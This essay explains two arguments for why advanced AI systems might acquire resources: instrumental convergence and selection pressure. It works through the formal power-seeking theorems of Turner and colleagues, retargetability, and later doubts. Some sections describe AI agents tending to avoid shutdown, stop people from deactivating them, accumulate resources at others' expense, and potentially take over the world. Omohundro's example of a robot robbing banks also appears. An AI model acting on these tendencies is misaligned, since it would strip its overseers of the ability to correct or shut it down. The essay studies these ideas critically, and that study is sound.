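# Will AI systems acquire resources because it serves their goals, or because selection favours those that do?

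## What are the two arguments?

In writing about artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means gaining control of things that are useful for many ends, such as money, computing power, data and access to other systems. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to acquire many resources, even if nobody built them for that purpose. They give two different reasons.

According to the optimality argument, a competent AI system will tend to collect resources because they would usually help it achieve its goals, whatever those are. The argument rests on what is best, or what training tends to produce, across many possible goals. According to the selection argument, if AI systems differ and the ones that gather resources last longer or spread faster, those systems will make up a growing share of the total, whatever any of them is trying to achieve. This argument rests on variation, heredity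 and differential growth. The two conclusions sound alike, but the premises have so little in common that a good objection to one argument can leave the other unaffected.

### Resources as a means to almost anything

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early form of the argument from goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He described tendencies to expect in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called them "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

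The standard example, from Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, even though nobody gave it a desire for money. The goal doesn't penalise dishonest methods, and Omohundro's list of likely consequences includes breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, extends the argument to "almost all goals", because nearly anything an agent could want done requires space, time, matter and free energy.

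The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that obtaining certain things would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals" and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

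The thesis is attractive because it could help predict the behaviour of systems whose goals nobody knows. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an observer can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. The observer could still predict its behaviour from its design, if the designers reliably gave it the goals they intended, or from human motives, if it were a copy of a human brain. If neither applies, the observer can still consider what would be useful for nearly any goal.

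Even very modest goals can call for a surprising amount of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32, then to check the check, and so on, each round adding a little less certainty than the last. If it gives up nothing to get resources and has nothing better to do, it never stops. Bostrom grants that an agent without easy ways of getting resources, or one that arrives after rivals have taken them, may find acquiring them a waste of effort. Some goals hardly need resources at all. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) mention the goal of doing nothing in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The thesis therefore covers only "a wide range" of goals.

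### Helpful to a goal, or pursued by an agent

Much of the later dispute is about the word "implying" in Bostrom's formulation. Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims that this word joins in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including resources, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

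Goal Realization is easy to believe, but Goal Pursuit is harder to defend because it is about agents, which usually care about several things at once. In Thorstad's example, money would advance many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow given a safe chance, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

To get from one claim to the other, a theorist has to assume something about how agents turn goals into actions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard assumption of expected utility maximisation, under which the agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the course of action with the highest total. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, though it leaves the content of the goal open. An agent that reasons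 this way need not become Thorstad's bank robber, because if its numbers already include fairness and other people's welfare, robbery can come out worse than staying at home. Whether the agent seeks resources depends on whether its values, taken together, favour doing so in the situation at hand.

The argument from goals also assumes that AI systems have goals. Bales and colleagues think this assumption deserves more scrutiny. They also report the main reason for accepting it, which is that systems with goals are good at complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them without their intending it.

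### Goals that one can count

The phrase "most goals" is vague, so proving anything about most goals requires a model in which to count them. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent takes actions that move it between states and collects reward over time. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

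For example, an office purchasing program has enough money for one item. The shop is selling a printer today, and tomorrow it will sell only a scanner and a desk. The program can buy the printer today or wait, and if it waits, it must buy the scanner or the desk tomorrow. A model of this choice has five states: undecided, owning the printer, holding the cash overnight, owning the scanner, and owning the desk. Each action has only one possible result, so every transition probability is one or zero. Once the program has bought something, it stays in that state and collects that state's reward every day.

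One possible reward function gives 3 to the printer, 2 to the scanner, 1 to the desk and 0 to the two states without a purchase. One possible policy is "wait today, buy the scanner tomorrow". It is a poor policy for that reward function because buying the printer at once earns more reward.

The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three items in six ways. In two of them the printer gets the 3, so the program should buy it today. In the other four the best item goes on sale tomorrow, so the program should keep its cash, provided that waiting a day reduces the reward only slightly. Cash itself is worth zero under all six reward functions. Waiting is better in most of them only because the program can still use its cash to buy either of tomorrow's two items, whereas it can't exchange a printer for something else.

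*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses "tend to" in this counting sense. Optimal policies tend towards an action if it is the best choice under most of the possible reward functions. The paper's theorems extend the count to a large class of MDPs. But a count such as four out of six only describes a list of reward functions, so the program should still buy a printer if the office needs one, even if most reward functions on the list favour a different action.

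### Growth without a goal

The logic of the selection argument comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which biologists and philosophers have restated many times since. In the most common version today, natural selection needs the following:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ in some trait, meaning any measurable property whose frequency can change.
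- **Heredity:** the differences carry over, so that offspring, copies or later versions resemble what they came from more than they resemble the rest of the population.
- **Differential fitness:** the differences affect survival or spread. Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies, persists or grows, relative to other types. It has nothing to do with health or merit.

Lewontin's 1970 wording was stricter because it required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why it is enough for the trait to be inherited. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and children take after their parents in height. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height then stops affecting the number of offspring.

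None of the three conditions involves goals or reasoning. Lewontin stressed that they specify no particular mechanism of inheritance and no particular reason why one type outgrows another. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat meet the conditions if one divides faster.

Lewontin's review also describes a case that involves nothing alive. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them, and a mutant appeared that could resist a chemical inhibitor of the copying. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the original doubles ten times in 41 minutes and the mutant about twenty times, so the ratio of mutant to original grows more than a thousandfold. The mutant has this advantage without wanting or planning anything. Without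 the inhibitor, both kinds doubled every minute and the advantage disappeared, so a type's fitness depends on its environment as well as its own properties.

Selection can also act on creatures that reason. The economist Armen Alchian applied the idea to firms in 1950, in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the thinking or motive behind the profit. Alchian added that the profit need only be positive, not the largest possible. The optimality argument is about the best policies, but selection can operate even when all the policies are mediocre, as long as some do better than others.

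*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the three conditions to AI, replacing heredity with "retention" and defining an AI system's fitness as its degree of propagation. Besides direct copying of a program, retention can occur when developers modify an earlier system or reuse its training data, or when one agent imitates another. Hendrycks calls some of the resulting behaviour selfish, referring to its effect on propagation rather than to any selfish intent.

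### A thousand agents, told twice

Suppose 1,000 AI agents sell the same service, such as translating contracts for small firms. Each agent earns fees, pays part of them to its owner and spends the rest on computing power, which lets it take on more work. Ten of them reinvest a larger share of their earnings than the other 990.

In the optimality version of the story, agents with unrelated goals all reinvest their fees because each works out that doing so serves its own goal. One agent aims to make its owner as rich as possible within five years, another to translate as many pages as it can, and a third to compile a complete glossary of shipping law, translating contracts only to pay for that. Each compares paying out a fee now with buying more computing power, and finds that the extra capacity will bring in more fees later, and with them more of whatever it is after.

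The 990 agents that don't reinvest are an awkward detail in this example, because if reinvesting serves most goals, most agents ought to be doing it already. Their owners may want the cash this month or have forbidden expansion, or the agents may not plan well enough to see the benefit. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such instrumental reasons, so if poor planning is the explanation, more agents should start reinvesting as they improve, and the number should rise because agents change what they do.

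The selection version requires no such change and no reasoning by the agents. Suppose the ten reinvest more because one developer happened to ship them with a different default setting. The settings differ, which is variation. An agent keeps its setting from month to month and passes it to any new copy of itself, which is heredity. More computing power means more customers and faster growth, which is differential fitness. The ten grow faster than the rest, so their resource share, the fraction of all the computing power that their type holds, goes up. It can go up even if none of the ten ever makes a copy, and even if the other 990 are also growing, but more slowly.

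Each condition can also fail. If the owners reset every agent's reinvestment rate at random each month, the rate is not inherited and the early lead does not build. If customers are so few that extra capacity sits idle, reinvesting brings no growth and only reduces what the ten agents pay their owners.

Both arguments can hold in the same market. Agents that plan well may reinvest because they expect it to serve their goals, and then grow as a result. Omohundro made a version of this argument in a 2008 talk, saying that economic competition and biological evolution both make agents more rational because rivals exploit the mistakes they find. But this pressure corrects only the mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system examining its own design could look for the others. Selection may therefore help produce the competent planners that the optimality argument assumes,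 but it doesn't guarantee them.

| | Optimality argument | Selection argument |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A range of possible goals, the actions open to an agent and their results, and the assumption that the agent chooses well | A population whose members differ in a trait, a way for the trait to persist or spread, and a difference in growth between variants |
| Output | The action that is best for most of those goals | The direction in which the trait's share of the population or its resources changes |
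| The 1,000 agents | Reinvesting serves most goals, so a competent agent will probably reinvest | The reinvesting type holds a growing share of the computing power, whatever its goals |

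## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues turned counts like the purchasing program's four out of six into theorems, and presented the final version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They prove that in environments with the right structure, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. If only the agent's long-run average reward counts, most also make it best to avoid being shut down. None of the theorems is about money, computing power or other agents, so it isn't obvious how far they support a prediction about resource acquisition.

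### A world with eight states

The paper's running example is a tiny MDP. From the start state, an agent can go up into a state called Off, left into one room, or right into another, and it can't leave any of the three. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through only once, and two spots beyond it, which are a and b in the left room and c and d in the right room. The agent can stay at a, c or d indefinitely, but from b it must move straight back to a.

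The setup so far does not specify a goal. It describes where the agent can go, and rewards are introduced afterwards, so that the reward function can vary while the environment stays fixed.

The theorems also need a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ near 0, the agent cares about almost nothing beyond the next step, and with γ near 1 it is very patient.

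A policy followed from some state produces a stream of visits to states. Adding up those visits, with later ones discounted, gives what the authors call a visit distribution:

f = e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + …

Here e(x) stands for one visit to state x, and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through. If the transitions are random, f holds expected visits. With γ = ½, an agent that stays at c forever makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to c. An agent that starts at a and alternates with b makes 4/3 discounted visits to a and 2/3 to b, also 2 in total. A policy's value under a given reward function is the sum of the discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward.

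Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing one visit distribution from a menu. The menu at state s, written F(s), formalises "the agent's options". At Off the menu has one entry. At a it has two, since the agent can stay or alternate with b. At c it has three: stay at c, move to d and stay there, or alternate between them. Alternating between c and d is never the single best choice, because the agent could always do at least as well by settling on whichever state has the higher reward. Such an entry is called dominated, and Fnd(s) is the menu without dominated entries.

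The menus also let us ask how likely an action is to be optimal when we are uncertain about the agent's goal. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions that represents this uncertainty. The optimality probability of an action is the chance that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes that action. Suppose D draws each state's reward independently from the same continuous range. As γ falls to 0, only the next state matters and the options beyond it make no difference, so up, left and right each have an optimality probability of one third.

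### From average value to POWER

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a definition from philosophy, in which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the natural measure of how well an agent can achieve one goal R from state s. It is the discounted reward that the best policy collects. Averaging it over the reward functions in D gives only a rough measure of power, because the average includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. The average also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent discounts later rewards less and less.

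POWER repairs both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns a total that can grow as γ approaches 1 into a weighted average per step. POWER is then the reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step on, averaged over the goals it might have, if it acts optimally for each.

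Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at Off gets Off's reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From the next step on, an agent at c can stay at whichever of c and d has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so the higher one has density 2x and mean ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. The POWER of c is therefore 2/3.

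Spot a falls in between. The agent can be at the better of a and b on every odd-numbered step, but it has to be at a on every even-numbered step, whatever the reward there. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which drops from 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) to 7/12 for one that weighs all future steps equally (γ = 1).

POWER is highest where the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. With eight states whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that maximum would be 8/9. The paper also shows that if two states can reach each other in one step for certain, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses little POWER through a step it can undo, but it can lose much more through an irreversible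 one, such as going through a door that locks behind it.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The best policy need not choose such an action, as a counterexample in an appendix to the paper shows. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. The agent can reach three final states from the northern state, but it can reach two of them more directly by going north-east, so for most goals going north is a detour. POWER also averages over goals, so a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals favour it, not on how much they gain.

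### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on D. If D puts all its probability on a reward function that gives reward only at Off, then Off has the most POWER of any state. The claim that Off usually has less POWER than c therefore requires a definition of "usually" that doesn't depend on picking a convenient D.

The theorems define "most reward functions" using permutations. Shuffling which state gets which reward turns one reward function into others, and the set of all reward functions reachable this way is its orbit. Option A is at least as good as option B "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, A is better than B under at least as many reward functions as B is better than A. Ties count for neither option.

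In the eight-state world, the simplest orbit worth counting comes from a reward function that pays 1 at a single state and 0 everywhere else. It has eight members, one for each place the 1 can go. Suppose the agent maximises its average reward in the long run:

| State that pays 1 | Best course from the start |
|---|---|
| Off | Go up |
| a | Go left and stay at a |
| b | Go left and alternate between a and b |
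| c | Go right and stay at c |
| d | Go right and stay at d |
| The start or either entrance (three reward functions) | Every course averages zero |

Staying on is better under four members of the orbit, Off is better under one, and neither is better under three. Left is better than right under two members, and right is better than left under two. The definition of "most" allows such a tie, which is easy to forget. Right comes out ahead when two states, rather than one, have a reward of 1. There are 28 ways to choose the two states. Right is a best move and left isn't under 11 of them, and the reverse is true under 8.

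The same count works for a distribution D over reward functions. Shuffling D means shuffling which states get which rewards in every reward function it contains, and the shuffled versions make up D's orbit. The theorems therefore cover an observer whose guesses about the agent's goal are lopsided, but their conclusion holds for most of the orbit, and the observer's own D may be an exception. If D draws every state's reward independently from one distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit contains only D and the conclusion holds for D itself.

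### Why the longer menu can't lose

The menu at a has two entries, "stay at a" and "alternate between a and b". Renaming a as c and b as d turns these into "stay at c" and "alternate between c and d". Both are on the menu at c, which also has a third entry, "move to d and stay". In the paper's terms, F(c) contains a copy of F(a). The renaming must be a swap, so that doing it twice restores the original names.

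Proposition 6.6 is the general result. In words, states with more options have more POWER under most reward functions. In symbols:

If F(s) contains a copy of Fnd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

The proof is short enough to follow with a single reward function R. Suppose R makes a worth more than c. Swap the rewards of a and c, and of b and d, and call the result R′. Then:

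value of c under R′ ≥ value of a under R > value of c under R ≥ value of a under R′

The left-hand inequality holds because everything the agent could do from a now has a counterpart from c that earns the same. The middle one is the supposition. The right-hand one holds because whatever the agent does from a under R′ has a counterpart from c under R. So each vote for a is paired with a different vote for c, which means the votes for a can't outnumber the votes for c.

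For example, let R assign a reward of 1 at a and b and 0 elsewhere. An agent at a receives 1 every step, and an agent at c receives nothing. After the swap, the agent at c receives 1 every step and the agent at a receives nothing.

If c's menu has a useful entry left over after the copying, as it does here, the paper proves that the reverse claim fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So the orbits can't all end in draws, although a particular orbit still can, like the two-to-two vote above.

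Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. If the courses that begin with "right" contain a copy of those that begin with "left", and the agent can't reach either region by some other first move, then:

optimality probability of right ≥most optimality probability of left, for every γ from 0 to 1.

Going right also tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent can't return to the start after going left. The paper gives the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce what the robot can do later, so the result suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it. Keeping options open in this sense includes harmless caution as well as alarming behaviour.

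The theorems compare states two at a time, so the majority of reward functions that ranks Off below a may differ from the majority that ranks a below c. They leave many pairs of states unranked, because neither state's menu contains a copy of the other's. Tarsney, working in a more general decision-theoretic setting, proves that any notion of power that could serve as a convergent instrumental goal fails to rank some sets of options an agent might face.

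### Why an average-reward agent tends to avoid the off switch

Exact copies of whole menus of options are hard to find in realistic environments, because one extra step in a corridor breaks the match. A more widely applicable result covers only the long run, for agents that maximise average reward. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so all that matters to the agent's choice is where it ends up.

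What matters then is the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the limit, which the authors call a recurrent state distribution. The eight-state world has six of them: all at Off, all at a, half at a and half at b, all at c, all at d, and half at c and half at d. Theorem 6.13 concerns sets of these long-run patterns. If set X contains a copy of set Y, and neither shares any state with the useful patterns outside them, then:

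chance that a pattern in X is optimal ≥most chance that a pattern in Y is optimal.

Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend towards the larger set. When the purchasing program is patient enough, it faces the same kind of choice, because it has two possible end states if it waits and only one if it buys.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states where the agent could stay forever. If there are at least two such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. If there are at least three, the reverse claim, that most reward functions make it optimal to end up in that one state, is false.

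The corollary applies equally to Off, to c, and to any particular square metre of floor where a robot might idle. A robot can pass through a spot on the floor without staying, but once it enters Off it stays there, so an agent that tends not to end up at Off must tend not to enter it. The shutdown result adds only this step to the corollary, and it needs no premise about fear of death or a wish to survive.

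"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When going left means running into a ghost, it leads to a single "game over" state, whereas other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. If the rules stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the scoring, an average-reward agent will still tend not to go left.

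The 2021 paper guaranteed only that avoiding Off is optimal for at least half of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that share by using several swaps at once. Take any reward function that makes Off strictly best in the long run. Swapping Off's reward with that of a, c or d produces three others that make staying on strictly best, and different starting functions never produce the same result. Each orbit therefore has at least three reward functions that favour staying on for every one that favours Off, so avoiding Off is optimal for at least three quarters of the orbit. The table's count of four to one is consistent with this bound. With n such alternatives to one end state, the guaranteed ratio is n to one, so in a world like Pac-Man's the reward functions that favour immediate death could be as rare as one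 in a million.

The result depends on how patient the agent is. Thorstad's summary of the theorems ranks shutdown below both rooms at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues prove this only for average reward. In their example, the agent reaches Off in one step but needs two to reach a, c or d, so no renaming of states can turn a path to Off into a path through a room. An impatient agent may have a reason to choose Off because its reward starts sooner. Turner and colleagues also show that an action which strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave the corresponding result about which action is optimal to future work.

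### What the proofs assume

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Later work replaces this assumption with retargetability, the property that changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect a decision procedure to other outcomes.
- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Most real tasks hide something.
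- The agent acts as if it knew the consequences of every action. There is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but few would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. An appendix offers a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows of. In its example, with uniform rewards, the POWER of one state is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing, 3/4 once the agent can find three of the five end states, and 5/6 once it can find them all.
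- One set of options contains an exact copy of another. Environments with repeated structure, such as three similar rooms, often qualify. Irregular randomness can break the match, and the authors leave "almost similar" sets for later.
- There is one agent. Anybody else in the environment, including a person with a hand on the off switch, appears only as part of the fixed transition probabilities.

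The voting counts every permutation of a reward function once, however unlikely a developer would be to write it down. The authors acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary member of the orbit poorly represents the one they choose. People dispute how much this weakens the argument that AI systems will behave dangerously, but it isn't a flaw in the proofs, which are about the count.

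### Where the conjecture about resources begins

The paper's closing discussion considers an intelligent agent in the real world that maximises average reward for some objective and begins to misbehave. The paper extrapolates from its shutdown result that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. It then conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad notes that the paper offers no extended argument for this conjecture.

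Part of the gap seems possible to close. Suppose each state includes the agent's bank balance, and everything an agent can do with £10 has a counterpart for an agent with £100. Proposition 6.6 then implies that the richer state has at least as much POWER under most reward functions. This result would be about having money, not acquiring it. Whether it is best to acquire the money depends on what the agent gives up to get it, and the northern detour shows that a state can have more POWER without being worth the trip for most goals.

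The part about other agents is harder to prove because the model doesn't include any. To prove that one agent's gain is another's loss, a theorist would need at least two agents, each with its own options, and a reason why one agent's options shrink as the other's grow. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

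Turner (2022) goes further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the theorems, and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner reasons that resources are limited, so an AI with a badly specified objective would compete with people for them. This may be right, but it depends on premises about scarcity, conflicting goals and the AI's abilities that are not in any of the theorems.

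In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a companion post about this work, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Turner objects to the role the post gives to reward. The theorems treat the reward function as a goal that the agent maximises perfectly, but in reinforcement learning developers use reward as a signal to adjust a system during training, and the resulting system need not pursue reward at all.

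## Do the results extend to agents that are trained rather than optimal?

Nobody can compute an optimal policy for the real world. Developers train a system by trial and error and use whatever policy results, so the theorems apply to trained systems only if a weaker property can replace optimality. Turner and Tadepalli found that the reward swaps in the proofs require only that the agent's choice change when the rewards change, even if that choice isn't the best option. They call this property retargetability.

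### When the choice follows the numbers

Some decision procedures have an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of possible outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single fixed swap turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. As before, each setting that favours A is then paired with a different one that favours B, so in any orbit at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

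With n such swaps, the ratio is at least n to one, as it was for avoiding Off. This holds if different swaps never produce the same setting and the theorist counts every swapped setting as possible.

Turner and Tadepalli's example is a game of Pac-Man with three endings: death by a nearby ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man avoids the ghost. Each column covers two of the six assignments, which differ only in whether the cherry or the apple has the higher value.

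| How the agent chooses an ending | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the worst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favours better endings exponentially | 0.007 | 0.993 | nearly 1 |
| Takes any ending worth at least 3, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Takes any ending at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always takes the ghost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result holds for every agent in the table except the stubborn one in the last row. For the others, the assignments that make fruit more likely outnumber those that make the ghost more likely by at least two to one. This includes the satisficer, which accepts anything worth at least 3, even though it sounds like a more modest design than a maximiser.

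The general result covers every decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full set of outcomes unchanged. It also covers some quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the best tenth of their options. The proof assumes that all options start out equally likely, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for a quantiliser that starts out giving more probability to things people normally do.

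"At random" here means that the agent picks an ending at random and then steers to it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A player who pressed random keys would soon run into a ghost. The 2022 paper therefore doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but still requires a good deal of competence. The agent may want something perverse, or pursue it half-heartedly, but it must be able to bring about the endings it chooses from.

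### A game that is hard to explore

The paper's longer illustration, *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows more clearly how much competence a learning algorithm needs. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and rarely scores. Suppose the reward at the end of an episode is a fixed number of points for each item the player carries, and the experimenter can swap the points between items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room, so it stays there however the points are assigned. Like the last row of the table, it doesn't respond to the swap, in its case because it lacks skill.

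A better algorithm might find the key in the first room and also explore three more rooms, where it finds a sword. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that remembers how to return to distant places, to be even more retargetable. Their argument is partly informal and is based on what each algorithm can find, not on new training runs.

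The prediction also depends on the kind of outcome training can redirect the agent toward. At the start of the game, the player has five possible moves, one of which is to go down a ladder. An agent that can be redirected among moves will choose one of the other four under most settings, even if going down is the only way to survive. Predicting that an agent will stay alive requires that training can redirect it among distant consequences, such as which room it ends up in.

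Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach many tasks. In 2022 they thought the only reason reinforcement learning agents posed no such danger was that the agents couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions involved.

Like the earlier theorems, though, this one only counts reward functions, and it doesn't prove that training gives the system a goal. Turner and Tadepalli say they are speculating when they suggest that highly capable agents may come to pursue internal goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

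### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the missing step from reward to goal. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training and that a reward function can represent it, though not necessarily the one its developers used. Training rules out many goals and leaves the training-compatible goal set, which is all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

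CoinRun, a platform game, shows why this set can contain different goals. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Now suppose the agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. The rewards that a goal assigns to those states had no effect on the training record, so anyone can swap two of them and get another goal that fits it. (This seems to need one more condition than Krakovna and Kramar list. If a different action in training could have led to the unseen states, a large enough reward there would have made that action better, and the goal would no longer fit.)

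In their model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas it can return to some other states indefinitely. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state that the agent can enter on the next step and never leave gives ten times its reward in total. If the reward is 20 for shutdown and 1 for that state, shutting down is better, with a total of 20 versus 10. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is better, with a total of 200 versus 1.

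A state qualifies for this swap if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. At a discount rate of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away. At 0.99 the limit is 459 steps, so more states qualify for a more patient agent. If n states qualify, staying active is at least as good as shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

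This result arises partly because shutdown gives a reward only once, whereas the Off state in the eight-state world gave one forever, and partly because no reward is negative. If every further step carried a negative reward, shutting down could be the agent's best option.

The fraction n/(n+1) is still a count of goals. Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that training draws the agent's goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which they list among their simplifications. A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that swapping the rewards of two unseen states never changes how likely the agent is to learn the goal. But they don't show that real training has even this property, and it would be strange if it did, because what an agent learns in one place usually affects what it does in another. For example, the CoinRun agent still went to the end of the level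 when the levels were new, rather than to an arbitrary spot.

### Turner's later doubts

Turner pressed this objection in an online exchange about Krakovna and Kramar's result, using the example of a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to head for the top right and then search for cheese there. Hardly any of the goals that fit its training would lead to this behaviour, since most of them assign unrelated values to the squares of a new maze. Turner concluded that a random draw from the compatible goals is a bad model of what networks learn.

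Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong. Krakovna replied that one can predict an agent's tendency to seek power without being able to predict its goal, and that a system with motivations like the maze network's would probably show some of that tendency. This may be true, but it restates the informal argument for instrumental convergence. The theorem adds no support to that argument without the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random.

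In the same exchange, Turner also regretted the "thousands of hours" spent on the power-seeking work and mentioned sometimes fantasising about retracting one or both papers. But Turner thinks better of the 2022 paper than of its predecessor, because real training processes might at least be retargetable.

In a later essay, Turner argues against counting functions to predict what training will produce. One example is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, yet networks trained this way do generalise. Turner was disputing the claim that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers, but the objection applies just as well to assuming a uniform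 draw from the compatible goals.

To answer this question, a theorist would have to count something closer to what training searches through. Turner suggests counting the settings of a network's numerical weights that fit the training data and finding what share of them produce the dangerous behaviour, but doubts that anyone understands large networks well enough to do this. Before expressing these doubts, Turner proposed an easier test, which is to train agents in simulated environments under many reward functions and see whether changing the reward redirects them. If it doesn't, retargetable training can't be the reason they seek power.

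Turner still expects training to make some AI systems seek power. Many tasks require money or computing power, so training that reinforces success at those tasks may also reinforce the habit of gathering resources. An agent might then reserve extra computing power just in case. This argument does not depend on counting how many goals favour seeking power.

### How retargetable is a language model?

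Retargetability has replaced optimality as the main assumption, but the training of current language models only partly satisfies it. Developers first train these models to predict text, which is largely imitation. Turner has pointed out that a reward function can't redirect imitation, because imitation favours whatever behaviour is in the data. Reinforcement learning comes later and starts from a model that already has many behavioural tendencies.

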